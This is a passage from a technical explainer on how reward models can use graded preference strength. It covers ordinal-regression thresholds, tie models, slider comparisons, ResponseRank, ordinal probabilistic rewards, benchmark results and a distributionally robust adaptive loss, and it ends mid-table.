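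The distances between thresholds also depend on that noise. If annotators often give both "slightly better" and "better" to similar pairs, the model places these grades close together. If they never mixed up two grades, the data would show only which grade is higher. The thresholds therefore show where on the reward scale annotators switch from one grade to the next, not how much an improvement is worth to anyone.

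### Counting every threshold

Afsharrad and colleagues also train with an all-threshold loss, which comes from earlier work on ordinal regression and doesn't require a probability for each grade. It adds up one term for each threshold t:

−log σ(Δ − t) if the grade lies above t, and −log σ(t − Δ) if the grade lies below t

Each term is a margin loss in one direction or the other. For "A slightly better", the gap should exceed four of the example's thresholds (−3, −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5) and stay below the other two. At a gap of 1, the six terms add up to 1.37, close to the likelihood loss of 1.41. (The formula printed in the paper puts the lower threshold of each positive grade on the wrong side, which would give "about equal" and "slightly better" the same loss. The version here follows the paper's own grade probabilities.)

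The two losses differ more on serious mistakes. Suppose the annotator called A slightly better but the model scores A 3 points below B. The likelihood loss has a slope of −0.96, and its slope can never exceed 1 in size. The all-threshold loss has a slope of −3.20, because several thresholds are on the wrong side of the gap and each adds to the slope. Serious mistakes thus get more influence, as they do under the scaled loss, but here the number of thresholds crossed determines how much.

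### Why the thresholds need a penalty

Learning the thresholds creates a new problem once the model has sorted every training pair into the right grade. Multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same factor above 1 keeps every pair in its range but moves it further from the edges, so the recorded grade becomes more probable. In the example, the grade "slightly better" has a probability of 24% for a pair with a gap of 1. Doubling the rewards and thresholds raises this to 46%, and multiplying by 10 raises it to 99%. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the total loss keeps falling towards zero as the factor grows, so no finite solution is best.

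The proof requires every pair to be sortable. If a pair falls outside its range, its loss eventually grows in proportion to the factor, so conflicting labels can stop the growth. In practice, a large model trained for several epochs can fit most of its labels. In one run by Afsharrad and colleagues, the model predicted the exact grade for about 85% of the training pairs. When they trained without a penalty, the thresholds and rewards grew throughout the run.

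To fix this, Afsharrad and colleagues add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. With λ = 1, the thresholds settled within the first 100,000 training steps. With λ = 0.1, the thresholds jumped suddenly between stable periods. The rewards became less reliable during these jumps, so the researchers excluded models saved at those times. The best values of λ lay between 0.1 and 5, depending on the language model and the dataset.

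Developers no longer choose a margin for each grade, but they still choose λ, which pulls the thresholds towards zero and shrinks the reward gaps with them. That shrinkage matters because reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the gaps. The penalty also doesn't guarantee a finite solution, although Afsharrad and colleagues say it does. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so a sufficiently flexible model can keep lowering the loss on a pair with that grade by widening its reward gap. In their penalised runs, though, the rewards stayed within a few points of zero.

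### Symmetric thresholds

The six thresholds in the example are symmetric around zero, so three numbers determine them all. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds must be symmetric if swapping the two answers changes only the sign of the grade. Their proof starts with the outermost pair, t₃ and t₋₃. At a gap of r, "A much better" has probability σ(r − t₃). At a gap of −r, "B much better" has probability σ(r + t₋₃). The swap condition makes these probabilities equal for every r, so t₋₃ = −t₃. The same reasoning then applies to the next pair inwards.

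Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that loss aversion or a bias towards negative judgements could make the thresholds asymmetric. This seems unlikely unless the order of the answers also has an effect. "A much better than B" and "B much worse than A" are the same grade, so a reluctance to criticise affects both ends of the scale equally. But a habit of favouring whichever answer comes first would shift the thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues found that their symmetric version usually outperformed the asymmetric one on benchmarks.

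### Ties and sliders

Some datasets record a tie as the only grade besides a win for either answer. A model that P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published in 1967 handles this case with one number α. A wins if the perceived difference is above α, B wins if it is below −α, and anything in between is a tie:

P(A wins) = σ(Δ − α)

P(tie) = σ(Δ + α) − σ(Δ − α)

This is ordinal regression with thresholds at α and −α. *TODO* (Guo, Yin et al., 2024) applies it to DPO. For pairs with a winner, it uses a margin loss with a constant margin α. For ties, the loss pulls the gap towards zero, where its slope is zero.

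Two answers to a question about the dancer Ninette de Valois show why tie labels are useful. GPT-4 gave both 8.5, but a popular version of the UltraFeedback dataset labels one of them as preferred. At a gap of zero, the plain loss has a slope of −0.5, so it would push the pair apart even though their scores are equal. A tie label leaves the gap at zero. Ties therefore supply some of the evidence of weak preference that developers lose when they delete such pairs or force a choice.

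At the other extreme, an annotator can choose from a continuous range. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) describes a website where volunteers compare online videos to help decide which ones recommendation algorithms should promote. A contributor moves a slider between two videos, from 0 (the left one is far better) through 50 (they are equal) to 100 (the right one is far better). Contributors can also rate their confidence from 0 to 3, so the site records the size of a difference separately from the contributor's certainty about it. The site also logs response times and slider movements.

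A slider position can give a finite reward gap from a single judgement. Let s be the position as a fraction between 0 and 1, and let Δ be the right item's reward minus the left item's. One simple model makes the probability density of s proportional to exp(sΔ). If people could choose only 0 or 1, this would be the Bradley-Terry model. When they can use the whole slider, the best-fitting gap makes the average predicted position equal the observed one. A position of 0.6 then gives a gap of 1.2, and 0.75 gives 3.6. Only the two ends of the slider still give infinite gaps. The generalised Bradley-Terry models of Fageot and colleagues cover continuous comparisons like these.

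Hoang and colleagues asked contributors to compare videos rather than rate each one separately because they feared that contributors would overuse the extremes or apply their own personal scales. Comparing videos removes differences in how harshly people rate overall, but not differences in how far they move the slider.

### When annotators use different scales

Ordinal regression has the same weakness, because it gives all annotators the same thresholds. It can handle a shift in everyone's grades. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved the training labels by one grade, benchmark accuracy hardly changed, which they attribute to the thresholds adjusting to the shift. Ordinal regression has more trouble with differences between groups of annotators. Suppose annotators who judge code say "better" where those who judge general questions would say "slightly better". With the example's thresholds,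 the best gap is 2.25 for a code pair and 1 for an equally strong general preference. Under reinforcement learning with β = 1, the first gap multiplies the odds of the better answer by 9.5 and the second by 2.7. Separate thresholds for each group could correct this, but each group would need enough labels to estimate them.

ResponseRank, by Kaufmann and colleagues, does not need a shared scale of preference strength because it uses only the order of strengths within a group, such as one annotator's comparisons. It sorts the comparisons in each group by a strength signal, for instance with the fastest choice first, and trains the reward model to reproduce that order.

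The loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. Each item in the ranking is a whole comparison, scored by its reward gap Δ, the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's. The method adds an artificial last item with a fixed score of 0. Plackett-Luce builds the ranking from the top by repeatedly picking one of the remaining items with probability proportional to exp(score).

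Take an annotator who made two comparisons, one quickly and one slowly. Let the current gaps be 2 for the quick choice and 1 for the slow one. The probability of the recorded ranking has two factors:

- The quick choice comes first out of three items: exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1) + exp(0)) = 0.665.
- The slow choice comes before the zero item: exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)) = 0.731.

Their product is 0.486, so the loss is −log 0.486 = 0.72. If the gaps were swapped, with 1 for the quick choice and 2 for the slow one, the probability would be 0.216 and the loss 1.53. The plain loss would total 0.44 in both cases, because it does not depend on which preference was stronger.

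| Current gaps (quick, slow) | Plain slopes | ResponseRank slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | −0.12 and −0.27 | −0.33 and −0.02 |
| 2 and 2 | −0.12 and −0.12 | −0.53 and +0.35 |

When the gaps are equal, ResponseRank widens the stronger preference's gap and narrows the weaker one's. The zero item keeps the weaker gap from shrinking below zero. It also makes the loss for a group of one equal to the plain loss, since the ranking then has probability exp(Δ) / (exp(Δ) + 1) = σ(Δ). Developers can therefore put each pair that lacks a strength signal in its own group and train on all the pairs together.

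Kaufmann and colleagues also explain the loss by breaking a ranking into pairs of items. Each comparison ranked above the zero item contributes the plain loss, and each comparison ranked above a weaker one contributes −log σ(Δ₁ − Δ₂), where Δ₁ is the gap of the stronger preference and Δ₂ is the gap of the weaker one. The second term resembles the adaptive margin discussed earlier, with the weaker pair's gap serving as the stronger pair's margin, but ResponseRank adjusts both gaps.

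This may also explain why Kaufmann and colleagues saw a regularising effect even when they ranked comparisons in random order. If one comparison in a pair has a much larger reward gap than the other, random ordering ranks it lower half the time, and the loss then shrinks that gap.

### What an order of differences can show

Ranking preferences by strength gives more information than ranking answers. Error-free votes produce the same ranking whether three answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 100. Ranking the differences between rewards separates these cases, because the two steps are equal in the first and unequal in the second. It doesn't separate 1, 2 and 4 from 1, 2 and 100, since the second step is larger in both, but adding answers with rewards in between would narrow the possibilities. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet, which shows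 that a complete ranking of differences determines all utilities up to their zero point and unit. The theorem requires a rich enough set of items, including approximate midpoints between any two, and differences that add up consistently.

A training set contains only a small part of such an order, and ResponseRank doesn't compare strengths across groups. If one annotator saw only close pairs and another only lopsided ones, the rankings wouldn't show that the second annotator's preferences were stronger. Ordinal regression could learn this from their grades if both annotators used the grades in the same way. ResponseRank requires only that the signal rise with strength within each group, but it discards any information the signal contains about differences between groups.

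The method needs a strict order, so tied signals limit it further. Suppose an annotator marked 90 preferences as slight and 10 as clear. Each ranking can hold at most one of each kind, so the result is 10 rankings of two preferences and 80 single preferences, which get the plain loss. Kaufmann and colleagues name this kind of imbalance as a likely reason why stated strengths helped little in their tests. A ranking must also fit into one training batch, since its loss depends on all its members at once.

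ResponseRank learns that one preference is stronger than another, but it doesn't tie "slightly better" to a fixed range of reward gaps. Unlike ordinal regression, it sets no upper limit on the gap for a slight preference. For a single ranking, the loss keeps falling as long as all the gaps grow and move further apart.

### Predicting a distribution of quality

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces the ordinal probabilistic reward model, which predicts a probability for each quality rating from 1 to 9 instead of a single reward. It uses a language model without adding a layer. The language model reads the prompt and answer in a template and assigns a probability to each digit from 1 to 9 as the next token. Rescaled to add up to 1, these probabilities form the predicted distribution.

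Training can use ordinary preference pairs. To compute the probability that the chosen answer is rated higher, the model treats the two ratings as independent and adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which it is.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Rejected answer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

The chosen answer wins if it is at level 2 and the other is at level 1, or if it is at level 3 and the other is at level 1 or 2. The probability of a win is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.57, and the loss is −log 0.57 = 0.56. Equal ratings, which have a probability of 0.30 here, don't count as wins, so they raise the loss. After training, the average rating serves as the reward.

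The Bradley-Terry model is the special case of the continuous version where every answer's rating follows a Gumbel distribution of the same shape. If the shape can vary, the model can represent a controversial answer by giving high probability to both 2 and 8. Learning such a distribution from choices requires varied comparisons. An answer equally likely to be rated 1 or 9 wins half its comparisons with an answer always rated 5, but so would answers with many other distributions. Comparing both answers with one always rated 7 would distinguish them, because the 7 always beats the 5 but beats the 1-or-9 answer only half the time. Most answers in a preference dataset appear in just one comparison, so the network has to infer the shape from similar texts. Averaging the ratings into a reward then discards the shape.

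Ordinary pairs also don't determine how many levels should separate two answers. Moving some of the chosen answer's probability from level k to level k + 1 helps only in proportion to the rejected answer's probability at level k. Once the distributions no longer overlap, the loss is zero, whether the ratings are 6 and 5 or 9 and 1.

To give the levels a fixed meaning, the paper adds a "bad", "normal" or "good" label to each answer, corresponding to ratings 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. In the simplest version, the loss counts only combinations of ratings that match both answers' labels. A good answer must then rate 4 to 8 levels above a bad one and 1 to 5 levels above a normal one, so the labels give information about preference strength even though nobody graded how much better one answer was than the other. Pairs without these labels can still train the model through the ordinary sum.

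In this simplest version, every rating from 7 to 9 beats every rating from 1 to 3, so when a good answer is paired with a bad one, the loss does not reward the model for rating the good answer 9 rather than 7. The paper restores that incentive by also counting combinations outside the labelled ranges, a technique it calls region flooding. To check the resulting scale, experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad answers. The model trained without quality labels generally rated the good answers above 5 and the bad ones below 5, and adding the labels moved the ratings towards 7–9 and 1–3.

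Clear cases are the easiest to classify, and the labels may be less reliable for other cases. For general-purpose data, an AI system assigned the labels and people made simple corrections, a process that may have introduced errors, according to the paper. Each label also grades a single answer, so annotators' personal standards can again affect the rewards, a problem that comparisons were meant to avoid.

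## Do losses that use strength labels beat the plain loss?

Losses that use preference strength have beaten the plain loss in some trials, usually by one to three percentage points of accuracy. The evidence is weak, though, because few experiments train a model with the plain loss on the same pairs, and most run each loss only once. Wang and colleagues found their scaled loss was the best of the three they compared. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, found the plain loss was the best of eight, but they trained all eight without strength labels.

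| Trial | Training pairs | Losses compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 6,766, graded by people | Plain, margin, scaled | Scaled ahead of plain by 1.0–1.2 points |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | about 80,000, strength not used | Plain and seven others | Plain ahead by 0.1–6.2 points |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025 | MultiPref, with several strength signals | Plain and ResponseRank | ResponseRank ahead by 3.0 points with annotator agreement, 0.6 with stated strength |
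| Afsharrad and colleagues, 2026 | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, graded by people | Three hand-set losses and three ordinal ones | One ordinal loss best in 7 of 12 averages, with no plain loss in the tables |

### The same grades in three losses

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of strength labels. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a reward model with the plain, margin and scaled losses, using the same HelpSteer2-Preference pairs for each. In a second set of runs, they started from a regression model they had already trained to predict each answer's helpfulness rating.

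They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four categories. Chat pairs a good answer with a bad one, Chat-Hard pairs a great answer with a merely good one, Safety tests refusals, and Reasoning covers mathematics and code. The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

| Starting point | Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
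| Language model | Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Language model | Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Language model | Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression model | Plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression model | Margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression model | Scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The scaled loss had the highest overall score from both starting points. When training started from the language model, it scored 3.2 points higher than the plain loss on Chat-Hard and 2.7 higher on Safety, but 1.9 lower on Reasoning. The regression model scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons, and only the scaled loss improved on that score.

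These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. A score near 92% on 2,985 pairs has a standard error of about 0.5 points. Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each loss, evaluated up to four saved versions of each model, and reported the version with the highest RewardBench score. They treated all the losses this way, but choosing models by their benchmark scores makes a small lead harder to interpret.

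Changes to the data mattered about as much as the choice of loss. Putting back the 10% of pairs with wide annotator disagreement lowered the best scaled model's score from 93.7 to 92.7. Averaging all the grades for each pair, instead of the three closest, lowered it further to 92.3. When Wang and colleagues computed strengths by subtracting the two answers' separate helpfulness ratings, the model trained with the scaled loss scored only 92.9, slightly below the regression model it started from. The regression model had already been trained on the same ratings, so training on them again may have added little.

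### Effects on the trained model

Wang and colleagues also used the three losses in DPO. GPT-4 models judged the resulting models' answers on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the judge grades answers from 1 to 10, while AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard measure how often a model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
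| Plain DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Margin DPO | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

The AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 1.7, and the 95% intervals on Arena-Hard extend about 3 points either way, so neither benchmark shows which loss is better. Wang and colleagues call scaled DPO the best of the three. The main evidence is a 0.08-point lead on MT-Bench, which they also used to choose among saved models. On Arena-Hard, all three versions scored below the model they started from.

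The grades could have little effect on training with the margin loss in this test. Its best run used β = 0.001, so even a change of 100 in the log-odds produces a gap of only 0.1. When gaps stay near zero, margins of 1, 2 and 3 give slopes of about −0.73, −0.88 and −0.95, so a "much better" pair has only 1.3 times the influence of a "slightly better" one. The small β doesn't explain the scaled loss's result, because that loss's weights keep their 3-to-1 ratio at any β.

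Kaufmann and colleagues tested how ResponseRank affects trained behaviour in three simulated movement tasks and one driving task. They trained reward models on 5,000 comparisons per task, using the true difference in total reward as the strength signal, and then trained a policy on each reward model. Policies from ResponseRank reward models generally did better than those from plain-loss reward models, but with five runs per setting, the differences often fell within the confidence intervals.

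### Wider gaps without strength labels

Liu and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2-27B on about 80,000 pairs with each of eight losses to see whether losses designed to widen the reward gap would improve on the plain one.

| Loss | Effect on a pair | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Widens the gap, with less force as it grows | 93.8 |
| Plain with temperature | Divides every gap by the same constant | 93.7 |
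| Focal | Further reduces the weight of easy pairs | 93.6 |
| Focal with penalty | Reduces the weight only of correctly ranked pairs | 93.4 |
| Hinge | Stops widening the gap once it reaches m | 93.3 |
| Tempered logarithm | Replaces the logarithm with another curve | 92.9 |
| Margin squared error | Pulls every gap towards m | 92.3 |
| Cross-entropy on single answers | Raises each chosen reward and lowers each rejected one separately | 87.6 |

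The hinge and squared-error losses use the same m for every pair. The experiment is therefore evidence against some general ways of enlarging gaps, but it doesn't test whether a "much better" pair should have a larger gap than a "slightly better" one. If anything, the squared-error result is consistent with strength information being useful, because that loss treats every preference as equally strong and scored 1.5 points below the plain loss. But squared error also differs from the plain loss in other ways, so equal targets may not be the cause of the lower score.

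The top five losses are within 0.5 points of each other, too close to rank from single scores. Cross-entropy did much worse, probably because it pushes the chosen answer's reward up and the rejected answer's reward down separately, so differences between prompts don't cancel out as they do when a loss compares the two answers.

Liu and colleagues could have tested strength labels on 73% of the pairs, using scores from ArmoRM, the existing reward model that had labelled them. In those pairs, the chosen and rejected answers were the ones ArmoRM scored highest and lowest of five answers, so probably few were close calls. Strength labels may add less when most preferences are already clear.

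The choice of data mattered much more than the choice among the top losses. With the plain loss, the same Gemma model scored 88.1 when trained on an older mixture of 700,000 pairs, 92.6 on 378,000 pairs collected by Liu and colleagues, and 93.8 on their final selection of 80,000. Further filtering to 66,000 pairs raised the score to 96.3, but Liu and colleagues were unsure whether this reflected a better reward signal or overfitting to the benchmark.

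Both kinds of loss were in use among leading reward models in October 2024. Skywork's model used the plain loss and scored 93.8. NVIDIA's used the scaled loss, plus an extra step that extrapolated from the regression model's weights through the scaled model's, and scored 94.1. The two models differed in size and training data, so comparing their scores doesn't establish which loss is better.

### Learned thresholds

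Afsharrad and colleagues compared ordinal regression with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, another benchmark of chosen and rejected answers. Three models, two datasets and two benchmarks give 12 average scores for each loss. The table averages these scores and counts how often each loss came first.

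| Loss | RewardBench mean | RM-Bench mean | First places out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal likelihood, symmetric thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 | 7 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 | 2 |
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 | 1 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 | 1 |
| Ordinal likelihood, asymmetric thresholds | 75.1 | 60.1 | 0 |
| Soft-label | 73.8 | 59.9 | 1 |

The symmetric likelihood loss leads on both benchmarks, but its rank varies by setting. With Zephyr-7B trained on HelpSteer2, for example, it scored 76.8 on RewardBench, while the soft-label loss scored 80.7. The large gap between the symmetric and asymmetric versions is surprising, because allowing asymmetric thresholds adds only three parameters. Noise or unstable training may explain part of the gap.

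The tuning may also have favoured the ordinal losses. Afsharrad and colleagues tuned those losses by searching over the threshold penalty, the thresholds' learning rate and how often to update the thresholds. They report no similar search over the sizes of the margins, weights or soft-label targets.

The plain loss appears only in a separate analysis of errors on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2 misranked 433 pairs with the plain loss and 282 with the symmetric likelihood loss, a 35% reduction that raises accuracy from about 85.5% to 90.6%. But 90.6% is higher than the symmetric model's main-table scores in three of the four RewardBench categories, so the error analysis may have used a different saved version of the model. The comparison favours ordinal regression, but it covers only one language model and one dataset.

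### The quality of the strength signal

Kaufmann and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much the choice of signal matters. They repeated each comparison on MultiPref 30 times, with different random seeds and training sets, and tested the models on RewardBench 2.

Ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points over the plain loss. It also matched the plain loss's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by each annotator's stated strength raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and using response times did not help. Since the method was the same each time, these differences probably come mostly from the signals and the rankings they produce.

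The null result for stated strength is imprecise. A gain of 0.6 points with p = 0.41 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.8 to 2.0 points, so stated strength could still help by a point or more.

Measuring agreement also takes several judgements per pair, which the 30% saving does not account for. Kaufmann and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a soft-label loss based on vote shares, which would use the same information more simply.

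ResponseRank also changes training in ways unrelated to strength. Even with random rankings, it beat three epochs of the plain loss on held-out MultiPref pairs, though not on RewardBench 2. How it groups pairs into batches may also matter. When Kaufmann and colleagues used the plain loss with the batches made for the agreement rankings, accuracy on MultiPref rose by 0.9 points. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by only 0.4 points, which was not significant, so batching probably explains little of the gain there.

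### Measuring the gaps themselves

RewardBench and RM-Bench give full credit for any gap with the right sign. The correlation that Kaufmann and colleagues used in their simulations measures learned strength instead. They call it the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) and compute it over random pairs of items A and B:

PDC = correlation between |u(A) − u(B)| and |r(A) − r(B)|

Here u is the true utility and r is the model's reward. Suppose three answers have true utilities of 0, 1 and 3. The three pairs of answers then differ in utility by 1, 2 and 3.

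| Predicted rewards | Pairs ranked correctly | PDC |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 6 | 100% | 1 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 0, −1, −3 | 0% | 1 |

The first model's gaps are all twice the true gaps, so the two correlate perfectly. The second model ranks every pair correctly but gets the relative sizes of the gaps wrong. The third reverses every preference and still has a PDC of 1, so PDC has to be used alongside accuracy. PDC also ignores overall scale, so it can't show whether the gaps are the right size for a given β in reinforcement learning.

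ResponseRank learned preference strength better than the plain loss in Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations, where the true utilities are known. The table shows average PDC over 100 simulated datasets of 50 comparisons each, with annotators who worked at different speeds.

| How the simulation produced choices | Plain loss | ResponseRank | ResponseRank with shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without errors | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
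| With Bradley-Terry errors | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| With a drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

Accuracy also rose, from 76.9% to 80.8% with Bradley-Terry errors. Using shuffled response times gave worse results than the plain loss on both measures, so a misleading strength signal can be worse than none. PDC can't be computed exactly for real answers, because nobody knows their true utilities.

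Afsharrad and colleagues also measured the average gap between rewards on misranked pairs, which fell from 3.827 with the plain loss to 0.501 with ordinal regression. They interpret this 87% reduction as better calibration, but much of it may come from the models' different reward scales. The threshold penalty keeps the ordinal model's rewards small, while nothing in the plain loss does this, and they don't describe rescaling the rewards before comparing them.

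Dividing all the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would make the two models' average errors equal without changing any ranking. The largest errors were about 20 for the plain model and 2.5 for the ordinal one, about five times the average for each, so the two distributions might look similar after rescaling. A fairer measure would divide each model's errors by its typical reward gap on correctly ranked pairs.

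Grade predictions are easier to compare because they don't depend on the reward scale. Afsharrad and colleagues report two figures for how often the symmetric ordinal model predicts the exact grade. The figures are quite different because they come from different datasets.

| Data | Exact grade | Within one grade | Average error in grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 validation set | about 55% | about 85% | about 0.6 |
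| HelpSteer2 test set | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |

HelpSteer3 has several times as many pairs, which may explain part of the difference. The grades are also distributed differently in the two datasets, so exact accuracy isn't quite comparable between them.

The HelpSteer2 result is modest but better than guessing. In Wang and colleagues' data, about 22% of pairs have an average grade that rounds to zero, or "about equal", and another 33% have a slight preference. Always predicting "about equal" would therefore be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 55% of the time.

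Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to the reward gaps of already trained margin, scaled and soft-label models. On the HelpSteer2 test set, these models predicted the exact grade 10.9–16.1% of the time and came within one grade 37.1–48.7% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn rewards and thresholds together. But all three models did worse than always predicting "about equal", which suggests a problem with the fitting. The thresholds were fitted to gaps on the training pairs, which had already been used to train the models for five epochs, and gaps on new pairs can be very different. Fitting thresholds on held-out pairs would be a fairer test.

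### Why the results conflict

Random variation between runs could explain many of the disagreements. Kaufmann and colleagues' p-value for stated strength implies a standard deviation of about 4 points on RewardBench 2 for the difference between two single runs, one with each loss. Results may vary less with larger models and datasets, but if the variation is close to this size, a difference of 1.2 points between single runs is weak evidence.

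Afsharrad and colleagues' test with shifted grades also suggests considerable noise. With 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training labels shifted, the RewardBench averages were 84.3, 82.8, 82.9, 80.8 and 84.6. The model with every label shifted scored highest, which should not have happened if corruption were causing these changes. The spread of nearly 4 points is larger than most of the differences between losses.

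The trials also differ in how they treat pairs whose average grade rounds to zero. Wang and colleagues dropped these pairs, while Afsharrad and colleagues kept them in HelpSteer2, which increases the training set from 6,766 to 8,677 pairs. Ordinal regression can learn from such a pair that the gap should be small, but a scaled loss would give the pair zero weight and ignore it. An ordinal loss can therefore gain from information that Wang and colleagues left out of training.

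Training length may matter too. Wang and colleagues found that training for more than one epoch caused overfitting with Bradley-Terry losses, while Afsharrad and colleagues trained for eight epochs and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. Long training should favour losses that stop gaps growing too large. But this can't fully explain ordinal regression's lead, because the soft-label loss also limits gaps and had the lowest averages.

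Strength labels should matter less as the dataset grows, because a model trained with the plain loss can learn more about strength from other pairs. None of these trials covers a wide enough range of dataset sizes to test this. In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulation with Bradley-Terry errors, ResponseRank's lead in accuracy was 3.3 points with 25 comparisons and 3.9 with 50, but real datasets have thousands of pairs. Comparing Wang and colleagues' results on a small dataset with Liu and colleagues' results on a larger one can't test it either, because only Wang and colleagues used strength labels.

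Finally, higher accuracy doesn't show that a model has learned preference strength. The scaled loss could improve the ranking just by giving less weight to error-prone close pairs, even if the model's reward gaps were no closer to the true differences in value.

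## How does the distributionally robust loss scale each pair without strength labels?

Hong and colleagues' adaptive loss gives each preference pair its own scaling parameter τ, which divides the pair's reward gap Δ and multiplies its loss. They want τ to be large for clear preferences and small for ambiguous ones. The loss uses ordinary chosen-and-rejected labels, which don't record which pairs are clear, so the training procedure has to set τ from the reward model's own scores. It uses only the size of the pair's current gap. The adaptive loss therefore applies one fixed curve to every pair, as the plain loss does, but with a different shape.

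### Distributionally robust optimisation

Training normally minimises the average loss over a dataset, and every example counts equally. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) adds an imaginary adversary, who changes the weights of the examples to make the average loss as high as possible. The model then trains on the reweighted loss. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, write the adversary's problem as

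maximise the average loss under Q, subject to D(Q, Q₀) ≤ η

Here Q₀ is the original distribution over examples, Q is the adversary's version, D measures how far apart they are, and η is the limit on that distance.

Suppose three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 4, so the average is 2. If the adversary changes their weights from a third each to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the weighted average rises to 2.5, and training focuses more on the third example.

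The adaptive loss measures distance with the KL divergence, which is

KL(Q, Q₀) = sum over i of Q(i) log( Q(i) / Q₀(i) )

The reweighting in the example has a KL divergence of 0.059. For two outcomes with weights w and 1 − w, the divergence from an even split is

KL(w) = log 2 − H(w), where H(w) = −w log w − (1 − w) log(1 − w)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at an even split. The divergence is 0 for an even split, 0.193 for 80/20, 0.368 for 90/10 and 0.693 when one outcome has all the weight.

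### An adversary for each pair

Hong and colleagues took their approach from a DRO method with a single KL limit for the whole training set, but they give each pair a separate adversary and a separate limit. The adversary divides its weight between the two possible orders of the answers. The order that the annotator recorded has a cost of −Δ, which is positive when the model ranks the pair wrongly, and the opposite order has a cost of 0. With weight w on the recorded order, the adversary maximises

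−wΔ − τ₀ KL(w), subject to KL(w) ≤ ρ₀

The constant τ₀ is a charge for each unit of divergence from an even split, and ρ₀ is a hard limit on the divergence.

With τ₀ = 1 and no hard limit, the distributionally robust loss is the plain loss minus a constant: its maximum is −log σ(Δ) − log 2. The adversary's best weight w is then 1 − σ(Δ), which is also the size of the plain loss's slope. With a hard limit of 0.193, the adversary cannot go beyond an 80/20 split, so w stays between 0.2 and 0.8 however large the gap Δ becomes.

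A standard way to handle such a limit is to replace it with an extra charge λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, that is just high enough to keep the adversary within the limit. The total charge per unit of divergence is then τ = τ₀ + λ, and the adversary's best weight is 1 − σ(Δ/τ). Substituting this weight into the objective gives the adaptive loss, up to a constant:

−τ log σ(Δ/τ) + ρτ, where ρ = ρ₀ − log 2

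For each pair, the training procedure uses the value of τ that minimises this expression between τ₀ and an added upper bound, τmax. It finds that value with a few steps of Newton's method. Reinforcement learning later uses only the rewards, so developers can discard τ after training.

A single τ for all pairs would achieve little, because the reward model could multiply all its rewards by τ and make the same predictions as before. Any benefit must come from varying τ between pairs.

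### Known choice probabilities

Hong and colleagues first analyse an idealised case in which a known share p of judgements favour answer A over answer B. Let Δ be A's reward minus B's. For a fixed τ, the slope of the average loss is σ(Δ/τ) − p, so the best gap is

Δ = τ log(p / (1 − p))

This is τ times the best gap under the plain loss. Substituting it back leaves an average loss of

τ (H(p) + ρ)

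which is a straight line in τ. If H(p) is greater than −ρ, the line rises and the best τ is τ₀. If H(p) is less than −ρ, the line falls and the best τ is τmax. This is their Proposition 3.1, and it shows why they need an upper bound: without one, the loss on a clear preference would keep falling as τ grew.

With ρ = −0.5, τ₀ = 0.1 and τmax = 5, the switch comes at about p = 0.80. The last column gives the best gap for a second version of the loss, with ρ₀ = 0.1.

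| Share preferring A | Entropy H(p) | Best τ | Best gap, adaptive loss | Best gap, plain loss | Best gap, quadratic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
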